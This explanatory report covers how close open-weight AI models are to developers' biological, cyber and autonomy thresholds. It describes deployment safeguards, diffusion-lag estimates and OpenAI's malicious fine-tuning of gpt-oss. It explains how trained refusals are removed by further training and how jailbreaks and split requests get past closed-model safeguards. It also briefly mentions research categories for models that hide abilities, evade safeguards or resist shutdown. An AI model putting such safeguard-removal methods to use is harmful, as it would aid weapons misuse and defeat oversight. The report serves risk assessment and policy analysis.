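# How close open-weight AI models are to dangerous capability thresholds

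## What a dangerous capability threshold is, and why open weights matter

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer commits to stronger safeguards. Developers set these thresholds for abilities that could contribute to very large-scale harm, mainly helping to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and conducting AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such scheme in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the schemes.

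Developers promise safeguards for models that cross a dangerous capability threshold, but most of these run on the developer's own servers and depend on the model being closed, meaning that users can reach it only through an interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model itself, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese GLM and Kimi series. If one of these models crosses a threshold, most of the promised safeguards are no longer available.

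### What goes out with the weights

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each part of the input counts towards the output. Training is the long and costly process of adjusting the weights until the output is good. Anyone with the file and enough hardware to run it can use the trained model without having paid for the training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes publishing weights from open source in the older sense, because developers who publish weights often keep back the training data and other components. Lacking these components hardly hinders someone who wants to change the model, though it would matter to someone who wanted to rebuild it from scratch.

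The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on chosen examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own style of clinical notes. Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests through training, and further training can undo this. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI brought refusals in gpt-oss close to zero while preserving its other abilities. Özcan and colleagues point out that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident, through small changes that seem harmless.

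For a closed model, trained refusals are only the innermost protection. In October 2024 Anthropic described four further layers that it planned for its more dangerous models:

- access controls, which vary with the user and the purpose;
- classifiers, separate AI models that read prompts and answers as they pass and can block them;
- slower monitoring, which examines conversations in more depth for signs of misuse;
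- a procedure for finding and patching new jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get past a model's restrictions.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed questions on some risky topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. The company also closes accounts. McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that it had blocked several accounts whose activity could have supported weapons work. Some misuse can be detected only from the traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) gives the example of an attacker using a customer's stolen credentials.

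All of these protections lie outside the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, and vetted organisations can use Mythos with fewer restrictions. Anyone who obtained Fable's weights could do at least as much with the model as vetted Mythos users can.

A developer's deployment safeguards don't reach a person who downloads a model and runs it privately. No classifier screens the prompts unless that person installs one. The developer can't monitor use or close an account, and a patch protects only those who choose to apply it. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than the tests suggested, the developer can't withdraw it, because people can keep and share copies indefinitely. A licence may forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's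 models despite an explicit ban. Protection against theft, a large part of what Anthropic promises at its thresholds, has no purpose when anyone can download the weights. The only remaining protections are those the developer built into the weights: the refusals, unless someone trains them away, and any gaps in knowledge left by removing hazardous material from the training data.

In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed part of its security standard. It reasoned that its biological scenarios involve large numbers of people having access to unguarded models, and that a widely shared jailbreak would be more likely to create that situation than stolen weights would. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model would give large numbers of people that access immediately.

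### How the thresholds read

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers three "Tracked Categories", each with a High level and a more severe Critical level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) arranges its thresholds differently. The table gives the wording in condensed form.

| Domain | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables novices with a basic relevant technical background to create known biological or chemical threats | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining and then deploying weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
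| Cyber | Removal of bottlenecks to large-scale operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | No separate threshold |
| Autonomy | AI self-improvement: an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains |

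Anthropic's second, higher biological threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model meets it if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

The biological definitions depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they have. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using frontier models as for a group using only the internet. Uplift depends heavily on the baseline chosen. OpenAI uses 2021, before capable chatbots were in general use, so the spread of strong open-weight models does not raise the baseline for the next one. Anthropic similarly suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for novel weapons.

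None of this wording specifies exactly where a threshold lies, so two careful teams could look at identical test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the High threshold in biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, and that the cyber wording is vague.

The 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework defines risk levels by outcome. A model is a critical risk if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, and a high risk if it gives significant uplift towards one without enabling it. A model that offers only what another model already offers would therefore not count as a critical risk. The scenarios concern cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the framework has no separate threshold for autonomy. Özcan and colleagues observe that the framework doesn't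 commit Meta to publishing results, and Meta released its most advanced open-weight series in 2025 without a public assessment against the framework.

### What had changed by late 2026

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework removed the "low" and "medium" levels. It also added research categories for models that might hide their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or resist shutdown (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). Research categories have no High level, so the autonomy threshold in OpenAI's framework is the one for self-improvement. Another rewrite was under way by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but OpenAI still used the April 2025 framework to judge its new model Astra on 1 September.

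Anthropic made larger changes. Its first policy included a threshold for models able to replicate and adapt on their own. In October 2024 it reduced that threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing, and in February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Absolute risk is the harm a model makes possible, regardless of what other models already allow. A model that could guide a novice to a working weapon poses a high absolute risk even if five others could do the same. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. The marginal risk of the sixth such model may be small, because a misuser could already use any of the other five.

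The February rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It still commits to reporting absolute risk, but it may now cite marginal risk to justify proceeding. The argument about weak protections applies especially to open weights, because crossing a threshold binds only the developer that set it, so one company can publish what another would hold back.

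Version 3.4 was still current on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met the automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement through the company's stock-market filings. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The policy allows this because a doubling of progress counts if Anthropic either observes or expects it. An open-weight model cannot match a forecast about another company's research, so comparisons are harder here than in biology.

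### The first biological activations

Anthropic first acted on its biological threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a set of stronger safeguards that includes classifiers aimed at weapons-related requests and tighter security for the weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, allowed a model to be deployed if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but it also could not show that the model was far enough away from it.

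Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls the activation precautionary because the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Part of the evidence came from controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and biodefence experts graded the plans. The group with Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. But acquiring a weapon takes more than a written plan, and Anthropic described such trials as imperfect proxies. Its one experiment in a real laboratory, an eight-person pilot in 2024 with an earlier model, found no evidence of uplift.

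OpenAI took the same step in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates software on a user's behalf. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. Wallace and colleagues, writing soon afterwards, kept this distinction between a precaution and a finding. They wrote that ChatGPT agent "has been treated as" High, whereas OpenAI had determined that its earlier model o3 was below that level.

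Matching Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent on biological tests therefore doesn't prove that an open-weight model has crossed the danger threshold, because nobody had proved that those closed models had crossed it. An open model that matches either one has still reached the point at which a developer stopped being sure its own model was safe. That is reason for concern, especially as the open model lacks the safeguards that developers added because of that doubt.

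Anthropic has since made a firmer judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, states that the model has the lower biological capability, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. Matching Mythos 5.1 would therefore be stronger evidence that an open-weight model had dangerous capabilities than matching Opus 4.

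In cyber, OpenAI similarly went from taking precautions to concluding that a model had met a threshold. Its models' score on one capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver must break into prepared systems, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that by December the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. Later models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, received that rating. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that Astra had reached it because, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

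### From a threshold to a date

Estimating when open-weight models will reach one of these thresholds takes several inferences, each of which adds some error. A threshold describes what people could do with a model's help and what the consequences would be. Assessors can't test this directly, because that would mean watching novices try to build a weapon, so they use proxy tests such as attacks on a practice network or questions about failed virology experiments. They then have to argue that a given score indicates the real ability.

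A model's score on a capability test depends on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or training to bring out the most the model can do. In late 2024, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best software built around models raised their average success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%. Open-weight models are harder to assess because the assessor has to anticipate what a determined user might add after release, with more money or better data than the assessor had.

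The diffusion lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one. It can be calculated when both kinds of model have comparable scores. If a closed model first passed a virology test in May 2025 and an open-weight model first passed it in January 2026, the lag on that test would be eight months. Adding a lag to the date a closed model first received stronger safeguards gives a projected date for open-weight models to cross the same threshold. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so a twelve-month lag in general ability would put open-weight models level with it in May 2026, provided the same lag holds for biology.

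The projected date must then be compared with the defence time, which is how long defenders need to put adequate protection in place after a capability first appears. Companies that sell synthetic DNA may need to screen their orders, and software makers may need to find and fix flaws. If that work takes eighteen months and the lag is twelve, the capability is freely available for six months before the protection is ready.

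## How the lag between open and closed models is measured

To conclude that open-weight models are four months behind closed ones, an analyst has to place models that took different tests on one scale of ability, then convert positions on that scale into dates. The choices made in each step change the answer considerably. Published estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten.

### From many tests to one score

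A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for AI models. Raw benchmark scores are hard to compare because testers rarely run every model on every benchmark, and because a benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, addresses both problems. It assigns each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two.

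The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats AI models as the students. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula, which is the simplest version of the method:

*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and *p* is the chance that the model solves the task. The function σ turns any number into a probability, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI looks for the values that best reproduce a grid of results.

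CAISI sets its scale so that a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task one time in five has odds of 1 to 4. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4, which is a success rate of about 71%, or about 3.6 times the first model's rate.

The method can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the questions within a test are equally hard. Model A takes only an easy test, model B takes only a hard one, and both score 50%. Model C takes both tests, scoring 80% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. C's odds of a correct answer are therefore 4 to 1 on the easy test and 1 to 1 on the hard one. A fourfold difference in odds equals about 240 points, so the hard test is about 240 points harder. Because A and B both scored 50%, B is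 also about 240 points more able than A. CAISI's chart for GLM-5.2 uses many such overlaps, among 35 models and 15 benchmarks.

The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in a similar way, using 41 benchmarks according to its *Overview*. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), describes this as stitching benchmarks together. ECI also gives each benchmark a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). When a model's ability rises from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A lead of ten percentage points on ARC-AGI therefore suggests a smaller difference in ability than the same lead on WeirdML.

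Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and they can't be compared with CAISI's. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. This is a limitation for measuring dangerous capabilities, since a model could be a year behind overall but much closer in virology.

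### From scores to months

Once scores are comparable, the diffusion lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model with similar ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so the lag is 187 days, or just over six months.

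On a chart of model scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the open and closed lines. The vertical distance on any one day is the gap in points.

Benchmark scores are estimates, so analysts have to decide what counts as catching up. In May 2026, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on resampled benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months under that rule, and six when Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's. The lenient rule is useful for estimating the earliest date at which open models might plausibly have reached a dangerous level, but the strict rule is closer to what most readers would understand by "caught up". Its result also matches the six-month lag CAISI found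 for GLM-5.2.

The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the end of 2026. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. The lag measured on release day is therefore the lowest it will be until the next strong open-weight release. Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, which includes the waits between releases.

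Announcement dates can mislead in the same way. Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, published test results for Kimi K3 in July 2026, some weeks before it planned to release the weights. Raschka counts from the day the weights become public, which is the right date for misuse that requires the weights.

### Closed models that no open model has matched

These estimates all include only closed models that an open model has already matched. They leave out newer closed models, because nobody knows yet when an open model will match them. This can make the estimated lag too short, just as a hospital could underestimate the typical stay if it counted only patients who had already gone home.

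A lag measured in months doesn't show how large the gap in capability is. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released on 24 April 2026, at about the level of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 one day earlier. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, and that 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

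It also does not give the date on which open models would reach GPT-5.5. They turned out to be quicker, as Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index by 4 November, about six and a half months after GPT-5.5's release. But the wait could as easily have been longer. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro on that index, while 14 points separated Kimi from Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Ergo's lag was 177 days and Kimi's was 93.

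The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also does not use the past lag to predict when open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It describes these two models, both from April 2026, as among the largest jumps AISI had seen.

### The general estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI published its first ECI estimate of the lag, which had averaged three months, or seven index points, since January 2023. The unrounded figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The lag varied widely over that period. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, with DeepSeek-V2, but Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the best closed model at the time.

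The May 2026 estimate of four months corresponds to eight index points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI described the gap as slightly larger than before, but the two estimates are weak evidence that the lag grew, because four months is well within the interval around the earlier estimate and Epoch AI had since changed its calculation.

CAISI estimates longer lags of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2. Its trend charts compare Chinese with American models, but both of these models were open-weight and trailed closed American ones. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, using data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks AI models can complete. Mozilla advocates for open-source AI, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

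Raschka's figure of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most recent. His series of lags on release day shows no steady trend:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. They find that in each new era, open models took about half as long as in the one before to catch up with the closed model that began it. This took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools.

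Three eras provide few data points for a trend, and the measured lag depends on the tests used. Raschka's 130-day lag for DeepSeek-R1 starts on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues begin their reasoning era with the same model, but on their benchmarks the original R1 had not caught up, and only its May 2025 update closed the gap. Catching up with o1-preview therefore took four months on one set of tests and more than eight on the other.

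Lags also differ between abilities. Epoch AI's list of its work, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag in cybersecurity.

### What makes the lag look too short

The largest known distortion comes from public benchmarks. Anyone can read the questions, so a developer can train on them or on close imitations, which can raise the score more than it raises general ability. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI finds that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers pursue public scores more aggressively.

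CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to match closed models about two months old on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. The model was eight months behind on CAISI's own set of benchmarks, which included private tests and which CAISI had chosen before seeing the results. GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. The table gives CAISI's scores, in per cent, for GLM-5.2 and two closed models.

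| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

PortBench is secret, and it is also better able to separate these models than the science and mathematics tests are. Models already score so close to the maximum on those tests that the scores would hardly differ even if nobody had trained on them.

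A wider comparison across 17 benchmarks in 2026 had a similar result. Open models were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Some of that difference may come from subject matter, as all the reasoning tests were private. Some may also come from leaks that favour closed models. OpenAI, for instance, had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private tests. Even so, a lag of three or four months, measured on mostly public benchmarks, probably understates how far behind open models are on unfamiliar work.

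Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can shorten the real lag because a developer benefits from a rival's research without repeating it. Cloutier and colleagues count it among the reasons that no advance stays exclusive for long. But a distilled model may be better at reproducing familiar kinds of answers than at handling new problems. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's wide deficit on cyber exploits, and Clark suspected from the model's excellent published scores that its developer had tuned it to the benchmarks. If they are right, a general score makes the model look closer to the frontier than it is.

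Unreleased models lengthen the true lag further. The estimates count from when a closed model is available and has public test results, but its developer may have had the capability for months. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying model in mid-February 2026. Adding 114 days to GLM-5.2's six-month lag would give about ten months. Defenders can use those extra months only if the developer warns them or gives them early access.

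### What makes the lag look too long

Poor hosting can lower an open model's score. To keep their questions secret, owners of private benchmarks often pay another company to run the model instead of using the developer's own service. These companies sometimes introduce faults that slightly weaken the model's answers, and testers may not notice. CAISI avoids this problem by downloading the weights and running them on servers it controls. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check for errors.

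Weak elicitation has the same effect. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for such problems. AISI did no tuning specific to the open models in its cyber tests, and says it therefore probably underestimates them slightly. When CAISI measured capability, it switched off the closed models' external safeguards but not the refusals trained into each model, which a misuser with the weights could bypass.

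The measured effects of prompting are small compared with the six-month difference between the two estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, so short estimates of the lag in general ability probably understate it. This could be different for a single dangerous task, because a determined misuser can spend far more effort on that task than an evaluator spends on a whole set of benchmarks.

### The lag to consumer hardware

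Many people who can download a leading open-weight model can't run it at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at one byte each, they would take up almost 90 times the 32 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card. Running such a model at a practical speed requires owning or renting data-centre equipment.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fitted on a single card of this kind, then priced below $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. This lag is measured from the best models of any kind, so adding it to the lag between open and closed models would double-count. Epoch AI based the estimate on four measures, including two sets of exam-style questions and a site where people vote for the better of two answers. It cautioned that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, which could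 make the lag in real use somewhat longer.

Epoch AI does not appear to have updated the figure, as its list of work on open models, which has entries up to 29 October 2026, contains no later version. A 2026 forecast implies a longer lag. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090, a gaming card, by late 2027, and called this conservative. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025, so the lag from the frontier to a gaming card would be about two years, twice the upper end of Epoch AI's range. The difference may be partly due to the kind of work, as Z.ai built GLM-5.2 for long tasks, while Epoch AI's measures mostly concern answering questions.

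## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study of gpt-oss

Lag estimates compare models as released, but people who download an open-weight model can train it further, and the result may be more dangerous than the version that was tested. OpenAI tried to measure this difference before it released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. To find the worst capability a misuser could reach, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. They called this method malicious fine-tuning.

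gpt-oss comes in two sizes, and the study used the larger one. It has about 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

### Why tests of the released version miss the risk

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates don't measure how good the answers would be if the model gave them. On Gryphon Free Response, one of OpenAI's tests, which asks for long written answers about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained the model not to refuse, it scored 62.5%.

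Further training can also add abilities that the released model lacks, even when the people doing it intend no harm. Much of the relevant knowledge has both peaceful and dangerous uses, so a company that trains an open model to be better at general biology or at finding software flaws could also make it more useful to an attacker.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip a model's safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Gpt-oss would have done little to slow such actors down, because OpenAI released the weights without tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning protections that survive further training, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025).

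### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The adversary also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted to favour whatever earned a reward. But it can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

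That last assumption depends more on expertise than on money. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum.

The adversary in this study is highly skilled, whereas OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help to novices. The study is still relevant to that threshold because one skilled group could do the training and publish the modified weights for anyone to use. People have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed.

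OpenAI simulated an attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss with the reinforcement-learning system it uses to train its own reasoning models, along with internal datasets that outsiders don't have. Most real attackers would have worse tools, but they wouldn't have to finish before a release date.

### What the team did

The team first removed the model's refusals through an extra round of training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts. They then produced separate versions of the model for biology and cybersecurity.

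For biology, the team trained gpt-oss to search the web while reasoning and to answer questions from public and internal biology collections. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, or step-by-step instructions for experiments. The team therefore had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, insert errors into existing protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

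For cybersecurity, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high-school, university and unclassified sets. The model worked in a command-line environment with standard security tools and could browse the web. The team blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no cheating. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The study left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework. Wallace and colleagues considered gpt-oss far from High in this area and didn't expect modest further training to change that.

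The main closed model for comparison was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into parts that look harmless.

The open-weight models for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. None received malicious fine-tuning. The team used jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals and tested them without web browsing. To estimate what browsing might add, the team also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently based on DeepSeek R1.

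### Results in biology

The table shows the percentage scores that Wallace and colleagues report on their four internal tests. Tacit Knowledge consists of multiple-choice questions about know-how that people usually pick up only by working in the field. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find the error in a published protocol. TroubleshootingBench sets the same task with protocols that experts have used themselves and that aren't available online.

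| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after training | o3 | Best other open model | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 80 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 36.4 |

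The trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon Free Response, and clearly lower on the two protocol tests. In the paper's text, gpt-oss is one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but in its chart o3 is about one point ahead. Both models beat the expert baseline only on Gryphon Free Response.

However, the baselines are not equally demanding. The 80% baseline for Tacit Knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers, which is usually higher than a typical expert's score. OpenAI's model card also gives a baseline of 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, and every model tested exceeded it. With that baseline for Tacit Knowledge, the trained gpt-oss was above expert level on two tests and below it on two. OpenAI's case that the model fell short therefore depends heavily on the protocol tests, and the baseline for one of them, TroubleshootingBench,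 comes from only 12 experts.

SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. Wallace and colleagues report that the trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Their individual scores are less even:

| SecureBio test | gpt-oss after training | DeepSeek R1 with browsing (Perplexity) |
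|---|---|---|
| Working with human pathogens | 53.6 | 50.6 |
| Molecular biology methods | 48.8 | 44.3 |
| Expertise that few specialists have | 47.9 | 43.1 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 36.4 | 44.8 |

The lead of 3 to 5 points fits the top three rows, but on virology troubleshooting the trained gpt-oss was about 8 points behind, which reduces its average lead across all four tests to about one point. The virology gap could be due to chance, since that test has only 101 questions. SecureBio also did a broader assessment that included manual testing, and found the trained gpt-oss generally better than an untrained DeepSeek R1-0528 but less reliable and thorough than o3.

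OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cyber even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

For that second conclusion, it was cautious to compare gpt-oss with open models that hadn't received the same fine-tuning, because this made gpt-oss look further ahead than it otherwise would have. But it also means the study doesn't show how dangerous the other models could become. Web browsing raised gpt-oss's Tacit Knowledge score by 8.4 points. If it did the same for Kimi K2, which scored 74.6% without browsing, Kimi K2 would reach 83%, above both o3 and the expert consensus. The gain might well be smaller, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the other models' worst-case capabilities.

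### Results in cyber

The cyber training made little difference. The trained model improved slightly on professional capture-the-flag challenges, but by less than the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that it scored 3 percentage points below o3.

The team also used five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. It rated four of the five as easy and expected that a cybersecurity professional could solve them all. Every model scored 0% without hints. The paper reports some success with hints, but the model card reports none. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card's are for the released one, which may explain the difference.

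An attacker can also retry until something works. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would help by fitting a curve to their results on the professional challenges:

pass@*k* = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α))

Here pass@*k* is the percentage of challenges solved within *k* attempts, *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. A lower α means that the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each extra attempt helps less. If *p* is 10%, the model would need about 13 attempts to reach a pass@*k* of 75% when α is 1, and about 173 when α is 0.5.

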